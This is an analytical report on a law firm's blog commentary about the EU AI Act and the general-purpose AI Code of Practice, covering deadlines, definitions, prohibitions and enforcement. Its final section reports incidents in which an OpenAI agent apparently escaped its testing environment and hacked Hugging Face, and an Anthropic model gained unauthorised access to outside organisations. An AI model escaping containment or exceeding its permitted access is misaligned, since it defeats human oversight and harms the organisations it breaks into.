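# Covington &amp; Burling on the EU AI Act and the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, 2024 to 2026

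## The firm, the law and the first timetable (July 2024)

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations take effect in stages over several years. Much of the practical detail is in guidelines, technical standards and a code of practice that did not exist when the EU published the law. Companies that build or use AI therefore have to keep checking which rules apply to them and when, and law firms publish commentary to help them. Covington & Burling, an international firm based in Washington, has done so since before the Act was final.

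### The authors and their clients

Covington counts over 1,000 lawyers in 12 offices. Its brochure *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts its AI group at more than 300 people and its AI clients at more than 275. A much smaller group writes the AI Act posts. Lisa Peets, who works in London and Brussels, co-chairs the technology regulation practice and sits on the firm's management committee. Legal 500's directory entry *Covington & Burling LLP* lists Dan Cooper as head of the data privacy team. Marty Hansen has spent over two decades on regulation, intellectual property and competition for technology and life sciences companies. Madelaine Harrington, an associate, wrote or co-wrote several of the posts that matter most here, and Sam Jungyun Choi is another regular author.

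They publish on three of the firm's blogs: Inside Privacy (data protection and cybersecurity), Global Policy Watch (public policy) and Inside Global Tech. The same post often appears on more than one.

The posts are free and usually a few hundred words long. Covington tells readers of Inside Privacy that the blog offers general information, that reading it creates no attorney-client relationship, and that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The site is also labelled "Attorney Advertising", as Inside Privacy's *Our Blogs* shows. A typical post closes with an offer to help with any queries, and *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (Harrington, 2025) ends this way. So the posts serve both to inform existing clients and to attract new ones.

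The firm is open about who those clients are. Harrington's biography lists work for "frontier model providers", meaning developers of the most capable AI models, on their duties under the Act. An older version of the biography, beneath a June 2025 post, lacks that line, but Harrington had already written in *EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* in March 2024 that the firm regularly advises "the world's top technology companies" on EU compliance. One client in the 2026 brochure is a model developer that wanted to know whether its services count as a "general purpose AI model" under the Act. If they did not, a whole chapter of obligations would no longer apply to them.

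Some of the lawyers also try to shape the law. Peets's biography describes compliance work "alongside legislative advocacy". Atli Stannard, a co-author of the June 2025 post, belongs to the public policy practice and guides companies through EU policymaking. The brochure says that practice can advise on "achieving legislative and regulatory goals", and in the directory Best in Brussels (2023) the firm claimed to have the largest public policy team of any law firm in Europe. LobbyFacts' *Covington & Burling LLP (Covington)*, a page of data from the EU's lobbying register, shows that the firm registered in May 2015 and declared lobbying costs of between €1 million and €1.25 million for 2017-18. LobbyFacts warns that the firm may have over-declared, and the figure predates the first proposal for the AI Act by more than two years. It shows only that the firm had an established lobbying business.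 Neither the brochure nor the biographies name the model developers or state what the firm argued for on their behalf.

Lawyers who answer providers' questions every week know which provisions cause trouble, and getting a date wrong would hurt their reputation. But they write for people who want to know their deadlines, exemptions and exposure to fines, so their posts are probably less useful on whether a duty is strict enough to prevent harm, or on what someone treated badly by an AI system can do about it. The firm's clients also want different things. The directory Chambers reports that Covington represented ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in negotiations with several providers of AI video models, so in that work the firm acted for the buyer. The posts are best read alongside the official text, to see what each one stresses or leaves out.

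### What the Act regulates

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are working products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers the general-purpose models on which many systems run. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for models apply to the model itself, however it is later used.

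AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive copy of the regulation, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is purely personal. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer who uses it to sort applications is a deployer. The Act applies to providers based outside the EU if they sell into it, and to providers and deployers abroad if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

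The European Commission describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans practices at the highest level. The original text listed eight, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Act sets no new rules for systems at the lowest level, such as spam filters and most video games. Most of the legal work concerns the two levels in between.

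High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. First, it can fall under Annex I of the Act if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift, toy or medical device, or a safety component of one. Second, it can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring, credit decisions, border control or law enforcement. In February 2024 the firm explained in Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act* (2024) that a provider can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it documents that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authorities can check that assessment and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs, write detailed documentation, make human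 oversight possible, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The transparency duties are lighter and apply to particular kinds of system. People should know when they are talking to an AI system. Providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as artificial, and deployers must label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, suggest a billion parameters as a rough sign of this generality. Every GPAI provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with lighter requirements for open-source releases. The Act imposes further duties on providers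 of GPAI models "with systemic risk", meaning those among the most capable at a given time or with an equivalent impact. It uses training compute as a proxy for capability and sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, for example because of how many people use them. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and assess and mitigate large-scale risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

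The AI Office supervises the GPAI rules. It is part of the Commission, so the Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules.

Covington's blog posts, which have no official standing, often refer to three kinds of official text that differ in legal force. The Act is binding. The Commission's guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act, which matters a good deal when it is also the enforcer, but they do not bind the courts. Covington's lawyers call the guidelines on high-risk systems "non-binding" in Inside Privacy's *AI Act*, the blog's running list of posts on the law. A code of practice is voluntary. Before the GPAI Code was finished, the Commission explained that signatories could use it, once approved, to demonstrate compliance, but that signing would not create a legal presumption that they comply. The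 AI Office may take a signature into account when it monitors a provider or sets a fine, and providers that decline to sign can show compliance in another way.

### The dates in the July 2024 post

The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, which fixed the dates of its deadlines. Harrington and Hansen set them out in a short post that month. Prohibitions would apply from 2 February 2025, GPAI obligations from 2 August 2025, and transparency duties and high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026. They wrote that most high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 would fall under the Act only if their designs changed significantly after that date. GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 would not have to comply until 2 August 2027.

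All of this is close to the law but simpler. The table compares it with the original Articles 111 and 113, which another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, reproduces in *Article 111* and *Article 113*.

| Date | In the July 2024 post | Also in the original Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices | Definitions; AI literacy duties |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI obligations | Governance rules; penalties, except fines on GPAI providers |
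| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; high-risk systems | Fines on GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI models from before August 2025 | High-risk systems in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Not mentioned | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Not mentioned | AI in certain large EU databases and IT systems |

The largest gap is in the fourth row. Of the high-risk rules, only those for the uses in Annex III were due to apply in August 2026. Makers of regulated products had a year longer, as the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows. The mistake is easy to make because Article 113 gives 2 August 2026 as the general date and then excepts "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations", a phrase that is unclear unless the reader knows that Article 6(1) covers regulated products.

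It would be hard to read a motive into this mistake. The firm's February 2024 post had correctly given 36 months for high-risk systems in regulated products (under Annex II, in the draft's numbering), and the July post linked to it. In June 2025, Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) again gave both dates, 2026 for Annex III and 2027 for Annex I. A lift manufacturer who relied on the July post alone would have prepared a year too early, which costs money but breaks no law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, has since moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

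The sentence on older GPAI models errs in the other direction, by suggesting that the rules start to apply to them in August 2027. Article 111 requires their providers to "take the necessary steps" to comply *by* that date. A provider who took the post literally might have left the work until the summer of 2027, when the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary should already have been in place. The two-year grace period covered only models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so a model released on that day had to comply immediately.

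The post's wording on older high-risk systems was more careful, because "most" leaves room for the public-sector exceptions in the last two rows. It put "significant changes" in quotation marks without explaining the phrase, though whether the Act covers most older systems depends on it. The recitals equate it in substance with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. A recruitment tool that went on sale in early 2026 could stay outside the Act for years if its provider made no such change, unless it was meant for public authorities.

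For developers of large models, though, the post's most important omission was probably the later date for fines. Their obligations began on 2 August 2025, but Article 113 delayed Article 101, the provision on fines for GPAI providers, until 2 August 2026. The AI Office's enforcement powers over GPAI models also date from August 2026. Providers therefore had a year in which the duties bound them but the Commission could not fine them for a breach. The post also left out the code of practice, which was due under the Act by 2 May 2025, three months before the GPAI duties began.

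Harrington and Hansen listed the subjects on which the Commission still had to write guidelines: the definition of an AI system, the prohibited practices, the transparency duties, the high-risk obligations and how responsibility divides along the supply chain, and the Act's relationship to existing product law. The Commission had indicated that guidelines on the first two would come within six months. It published both in February 2025, the month the prohibitions began to apply.

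## The first obligations and the Commission's first guidelines (February to June 2025)

The prohibitions, the definition of an AI system and the "AI literacy" duty began to apply on 2 February 2025. The literacy duty requires organisations to ensure that people who work with AI on their behalf understand it well enough. The Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February, two days after companies had to start complying with them, and guidelines on the definition on 6 February.

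Both documents were drafts. When it approved the text on prohibited practices, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it would formally adopt the guidelines once every language version was ready, and that they would apply only from then. The German regulator's page, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, shows that the translations were available from 29 July 2025. Covington's posts describe both sets of guidelines as published, without saying they were drafts. This omission matters little because the guidelines are not binding even in their final form.

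### What counts as an AI system

The prohibitions, the high-risk rules and the literacy duty apply only to software that meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Harrington, Choi and Peets go through the definition's seven elements in a post on Inside Privacy, with a paragraph number for almost every statement, which makes the post easy to check. An AI system (1) is machine-based, (2) has some autonomy and (3) may adapt after deployment. It (4) pursues explicit or implicit objectives and (5) infers from its input how to generate (6) outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that (7) can influence a physical or virtual environment.

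Most of these elements exclude very little. All software runs on a machine, and *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) counts even biological systems as machines if they can compute. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies as autonomous if it produces an output that nobody controlled or specified exactly. Objectives can be goals that a developer wrote into the code or that are only implicit in the training data. The influence on the environment can be as slight as a change to a data flow.

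The Commission calls inference indispensable because it is mainly what separates AI systems from other software. The Act's recitals distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software" and from systems that only execute rules written by people. On the Commission's reading, a system that infers *how to* generate an output must either get its method from data or reason from knowledge that experts have encoded. Developers train a spam filter on emails that people have labelled, and it learns the patterns that distinguish spam. A database search for everyone who bought a product last month only follows an instruction. Adaptiveness, meaning the ability to go on learning while in use, is optional because the Act says only that a system "may" have it, so a spam filter that never changes after release is still an AI system.

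The Commission put four kinds of simple software outside the definition:

- basic data processing, such as a spreadsheet or a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by preset rules
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average
- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that speeds up an established weather model

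Covington's lawyers name the four groups but give no examples. They repeat the Commission's explanation that some of these systems can infer but have a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output".

The problem is the last group, where the Commission mentions "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Regression is a standard statistical technique that can estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on a legal blog, points out that lenders and insurers often use it for assessing credit risk and underwriting, which could be high-risk uses if an AI system performed them. If the definition excludes regression, a bank could keep its scoring model outside the high-risk rules.

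The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) rejects that reading. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion covers regression only as an aid to optimisation, and that a regression model used to decide who receives public benefits is an AI system. ICCL also finds that the Commission contradicts the recitals, under which the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing. The Commission writes that these methods can infer and still do not go beyond it. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system is not AI, which ICCL calls "bizarre". ICCL's reading fits the Act better, because credit decisions are on the high-risk list for their effect on applicants, however old the method. But a lender could still cite the Commission's wording to argue that its regression model is excluded.

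Lawyers at Linklaters, in Conventus Law's *EU*, also complain that the guidelines "leave plenty of grey". They doubt that this matters much, because the heavily regulated uses will often need technology that is clearly AI, though credit scoring is an exception.

Covington's post does not mention regression. The only doubt it raises is about the fourth element, where it calls the line between a system's "objectives" and its "intended purpose" "not wholly clear". Objectives are internal to the system, while the intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions and sales material. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's AI assistant is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, and its intended purpose is to help a particular department with certain tasks. The doubt is reasonable, because "answering the department's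 questions accurately" could be either. However, the post makes the example harder to follow by giving only the part about purpose. The distinction matters because a new intended purpose can make an ordinary system high-risk.

### Four prohibitions and where they stop

The prohibitions carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities could enforce them from 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The AI Omnibus added another prohibition in 2026.

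The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the original eight prohibitions in about 135 pages. Around 40 of those pages deal with live facial recognition by the police, which Covington's summary on Inside Privacy mentions only in a parenthesis. The summary treats predictive policing mainly as a risk for private companies that work for the police. This focus suits commercial clients, but the summary also omits the ban on using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation, which applies to businesses too.

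Four of their takeaways concern practices that many companies would recognise. The table gives examples from the Commission on each side of the line.

| Practice | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or exploitative advertising | Advertising predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble | Personalising adverts to users' preferences, without manipulative techniques |
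| Social scoring | A life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank | A car insurer charges a driver more because a device in the car shows speeding, in proportion to the risk |
| Facial image scraping | A company scrapes social media for faces and matches them to photos that users upload | A set of facial images for training or testing AI models, if nobody is identified |
| Emotion recognition | A call centre tracks its employees' anger from their voices | A call centre tracks its customers' anger from their voices |

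On advertising, the lawyers stress that personalisation is "not *inherently* manipulative" and add that compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, should reduce the risk. The Commission also names consumer law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The lawyers' quotation from the Act stops just before the condition that the manipulation must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission calls this condition essential, and it is why a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is allowed. Omitting it makes the ban look wider than it is, which hardly serves the firm's clients, so brevity is a more likely explanation than bias.

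The social scoring takeaway has a similar gap. According to the post, it is unacceptable for an insurer to use "individuals' spending and financial information to determine eligibility for life insurance". In the European Commission's example, the information comes from a bank and is *unrelated* to whether the person is eligible. That word matters because the Act prohibits a social score only if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. The lawyers shorten both conditions to "certain detrimental outcomes". An insurer who read only the post might conclude that it could never use financial data. It would also miss the Commission's warning that, if an authority checks, the provider and the deployer have to show that their scoring is legitimate and uses only related data.

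The post's takeaway on faces is accurate and reassuring for developers of image models. The Commission goes further and exempts systems that harvest facial images to build models that generate pictures of fictitious people. But the post omits that the ban applies to any database that *can* be used for facial recognition, even if it also has another purpose, so calling a collection "training data" does not settle whether the ban applies. Respecting websites' opt-out instructions when scraping does not help a company either.

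The lawyers correctly report that the ban on emotion recognition protects workers and not customers, and that a system that detects a pilot's fatigue is allowed because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. In their call-centre example, they do not mention that a system used on customers is still high-risk. They say earlier in the post that systems exempt from a ban may be high-risk, but a client with a call centre would probably look at the example. The Commission reads "workplace" broadly enough to include job applicants and the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly, so an employer may not, for instance, use emotion recognition to look for burnout.

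### Providers of general-purpose systems

The prohibitions also cover general-purpose systems such as chatbots, whose providers cannot know every use in advance. Providers must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or to be used directly for a prohibited practice. Covington's lawyers tell providers to build in safeguards against misuse, forbid deployers to use the system for prohibited practices, and give deployers instructions on human oversight.

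This is a fair summary of what the European Commission expects, but it leaves out the limits. Providers have to prevent only misuse that is reasonably foreseeable, and only through measures that are feasible and proportionate. How much they can do depends on the practice. The provider of a chatbot that might manipulate its users can change the design, add technical safeguards and restrict some uses before release. If a general-purpose system can recognise emotions, its provider may have no way of knowing whether a customer will use it on employees. The provider then relies mainly on contract terms and instructions, but is still expected to act if it learns of misuse, for example from a report or from checks on its own platform. The post does not mention this duty. The Commission adds that monitoring for misuse must not become general surveillance of customers.

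A contract term does not protect the customer either. An employer who uses the system to read workers' emotions breaks the law whether or not the provider's terms allowed it.

The lawyers note that, before release, developers may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. They do not mention that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a city that tries out facial recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival has to follow the Act's rules.

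### AI literacy and its two enforcement dates

The European Commission said at the end of its guidelines on the definition of an AI system that the vast majority of systems would face no requirements under the Act. That overlooks Article 4, the literacy duty, which covers every provider and deployer of an AI system. *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from the Commission dated May 2025, confirms that even a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements has to tell them about risks such as hallucination (false output that looks plausible).

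Covington wrote about the duty in two posts on Inside Privacy. The first reports on a Commission webinar of 20 February 2025, at which three companies described how they combined general AI awareness training with training for particular roles. A Commission representative encouraged companies to keep records of their training and said that formal certificates were unnecessary. The second post summarises the May document, under which companies should train everyone who deals directly with AI systems, including contractors and service providers. A programme should at least give a general understanding of AI and take account of whether the company provides or deploys AI, how risky its systems are, what its staff already know and where they use the systems. Asking staff to read the instructions for use may not be enough.

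The second post is stricter than its source about training. The lawyers write that the duty "requires organizations to train" these people, whereas the Commission said that it did not intend to impose mandatory training and that other measures might be enough. The stricter version is sound practical advice. Ropes & Gray (2025), another law firm, read the same document as saying that training was not mandatory, but still warned that regulators would look closely at any company that did not provide it.

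The two posts give different dates for enforcement. At the webinar, the Commission representative said that national authorities would start in August 2025, the deadline for member states to appoint them. The lawyers seem to have reported this correctly, because Credo AI, an AI governance company, also got that date from the AI Office. The May document put the start a year later, giving 3 August 2026 in one answer and 2 August 2026 in the next. Covington reported only 3 August. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of a later Commission release, gives 2 August. By then the AI Omnibus had softened the AI literacy duty, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI Literacy* (2026) explains.

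The second post links to the first and says that the Commission "clarifies" the timing, without saying that the earlier date was wrong. A company that relied on the February post would have hurried to meet a duty that already bound it, so it lost little. The later date was riskier because it could lead companies to wait. People harmed by poorly trained staff could already try to sue under national law, which only the first post mentions. Ropes & Gray also noticed that the Commission had avoided a question about whether authorities could later penalise failures dating back to February 2025. The Commission replied only that "the prohibitions apply since 2 February 2025", which did not address the literacy duty. Covington's lawyers did not raise this point, though a client considering delaying its training until 2026 would have needed to know it.

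## The Code of Practice and the duties of general-purpose model providers (November 2024 to August 2026)

The Act gives GPAI providers little detail on how to meet the duties that began on 2 August 2025. For example, providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act does not specify how to test for a risk or how much risk is too much. It leaves such questions to a code of practice. Covington's account of the Code is a 29 July 2025 post on Inside Global Tech by Harrington and Dumitha Gunawardene, an associate in commercial litigation. They describe the finished text and mention the previous draft only to note what the final version omits.

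### Three drafts and a missed deadline

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The third came about three weeks later than the European Commission had announced. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, still gave 2 May as the date for the final version, in line with the Act's deadline. The final version was published on 10 July, 23 days before providers' duties took effect.

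The third draft drew criticism from both industry and advocates of stricter rules. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, objected to the draft's copyright and transparency duties and its requirements for outside risk assessments. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the working groups, thought the draft too weak. It warned that the requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" and complained that providers had to disclose little more than their contact details.

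Industry got more of what it wanted. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, by the European Commission's count, and the final text has ten. The drop alone is weak evidence that industry gained, because drafters can merge commitments without weakening them. But the cuts that Harrington and Gunawardene list all reduce what providers have to do, and the final transparency chapter still lets providers withhold most of their documentation from the public.

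### What signatories promise

The transparency chapter has three measures. Signatories keep the model's documentation up to date for downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on the model) and, on request, for the AI Office. They publish contact details so that both can ask for information. They also check the documentation for quality, keep it as evidence and protect it from unintended changes. The Code includes a documentation form, which the lawyers correctly describe as optional. The lawyers don't mention two details a compliance team would want, which are that a signatory normally has 14 days to answer a downstream provider's request for more information and must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

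In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to adopt a copyright policy, crawl only material they can lawfully access, and respect machine-readable opt-outs. They must also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and give rightsholders a contact point for complaints. Harrington and Gunawardene warn that these measures do not guarantee compliance with EU copyright law. The chapter covers only the AI Act's requirement to have a policy, so a court could still find that a signatory had infringed copyright.

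The lawyers also noticed that the final text dropped a commitment from this chapter. The previous draft would have required signatories to obtain adequate information about training content that they had not crawled themselves. The final text covers crawlers that a provider runs or has someone run on its behalf. Under the Code, a provider that licenses or downloads a dataset compiled by someone else does not have to find out whether the compiler respected opt-outs. This is a large gap, because developers often use such datasets.

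The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments can be read as one process. A provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing risk. For each model, it then identifies and analyses the systemic risks and compares the results with acceptance criteria it has set itself. For example, if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the provider could test how much the model improves a novice's performance on related tasks and treat any large improvement as unacceptable. If the model exceeds that limit, the provider adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers, and assesses the risk again. It also has to protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on against theft and unauthorised access. The provider then reports the assessment and safeguards to the AI Office in a Model Report.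 The remaining commitments cover responsibilities inside the company, serious incidents and record-keeping.

The post understates one important requirement of the Code. The lawyers write that a provider that finds the risks unacceptable commits to "deciding whether to continue" with the model. This is close to the wording of the commitment itself, but under the accompanying measure, signatories will proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. Clients who read only the post might think they could weigh an unacceptable risk against commercial benefits and go ahead. However, each provider chooses its own criteria, so the rule's strictness in practice depends on what the provider will accept and whether the AI Office objects.

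The post gives only a line to the commitment on internal responsibilities, but the European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses it at length and includes a detailed checklist. Providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. In a typical company, these might fall to a board committee, the head of research, a chief risk officer and the internal auditors. The commitment also requires providers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

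Harrington and Gunawardene found two more cuts in this chapter. One deleted commitment would have required larger signatories to share best practices for evaluating models and for assessing and mitigating risk. The other would have required signatories to "advance research on and implement more stringent security mitigations", in line with a goal called RAND SL4. RAND, a research organisation, defines five levels of security for an AI model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The fourth level should withstand most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Signatories must still secure their models, but the Code no longer commits them to work towards that level. The lawyers describe the cuts as simplification, as a provider would, and do not discuss whether they make the Code less safe.

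### What signing brings

The post gives a good explanation of the legal effect of signing. Providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing does not guarantee it, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

The lawyers also quote the Commission's promise that, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". This was less significant than it sounds, because the Commission could not fine any GPAI provider before that date. The promise's main value was probably to reassure signatories that they could later argue against penalties for gaps in the first year. Companies that had not signed could not rely on it.

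The post is less clear about two steps that were still to come. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would assess whether the Code was adequate. The Commission could then approve it through an implementing act, a binding decision that would give it "general validity" across the EU. The lawyers write in their opening paragraph that the Commission "is expected to" adopt such an act, but near the end they write that it "may". The second wording is right, because under Article 56 of the Act the Commission "may" approve a code this way (European Union, 2024).

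CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025. The AI Board made a separate assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted an implementing act. The post implies that the Code becomes a means of demonstrating compliance only with that act, but the Commission has treated it as one since the favourable opinion, so the act makes little difference to most providers.

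The companies that had signed the Code by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Providers that refuse to sign the Code still have the same duties under the AI Act. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, asks them to report how they intend to comply. The AI Office may also ask them more questions, because it cannot check them against a text they have already accepted. For a large developer, the choice is mostly between following the Code's method and having to defend its own. OpenAI chose to follow the Code. Two days before enforcement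 began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on how the company matched its practices to it.

### Which models and which modifications count

The Code is relevant only to companies that provide a GPAI model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) help companies work out whether they do. The July post mentions these guidelines in one sentence.

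The Commission's main measure is again training compute. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just over the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times the threshold.

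The Act's own threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. A provider whose model reaches it has to notify the Commission. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would fall just below the threshold, at about 9 × 10^24 operations.

Many companies fine-tune another provider's model, meaning that they train it further on their own data, instead of training one from scratch. The Commission did not want all of them to become GPAI providers. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24, so a company that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^23 operations does not become a provider. That much compute would be enough to make a model trained from scratch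 general-purpose.

If the company does not know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a general threshold, which is 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other. In the example, the limit would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22, and the company's fine-tuning would be fifteen times the limit. A company planning a large modification should therefore ask the original developer for the figure. A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its modification, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the duties are much heavier.

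Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a post by another law firm, gives two dates for these guidelines, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026. The first is probably a slip for 18 July 2025, the only date on the European Commission's download page in spring 2026. The post also describes the same 10^23 threshold as the 2025 text. This does not rule out a revised version in July 2026, so a company close to one of the limits should check the Commission's site.

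### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from GPAI providers, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported that the AI Office preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those failed.

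The informal phase ended on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. He read the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expected providers to have prepared their documents and either signed the Code or covered its three chapters in another way. A client who understood from the July 2025 post that the leniency would end in August 2026 therefore had the right date.

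Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described two sets of questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Over 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The deleted RAND commitment had addressed model theft. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine, and fines for breaking the GPAI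 rules can reach 3% of annual turnover.

These requests followed security incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen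 has confirmed that the AI Office sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but has not named the recipients.

It is uncertain whether the Act applies to such incidents. Its GPAI duties attach to models on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before release. Lawyers cited by Constantin conclude that the Commission has no authority over the testing in question. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can cover a model even if its developer never releases it. The recitals partly support that view. They exclude a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that breaks into other organisations' systems may well affect people's rights, in which case the exclusion would not apply.

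The Code covers more than the exemption suggests, because signatories promise to report serious incidents "throughout the model lifecycle", which includes development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a provider only for breaking the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, the Code may give the AI Office a reason to ask about them but no power to impose a penalty.

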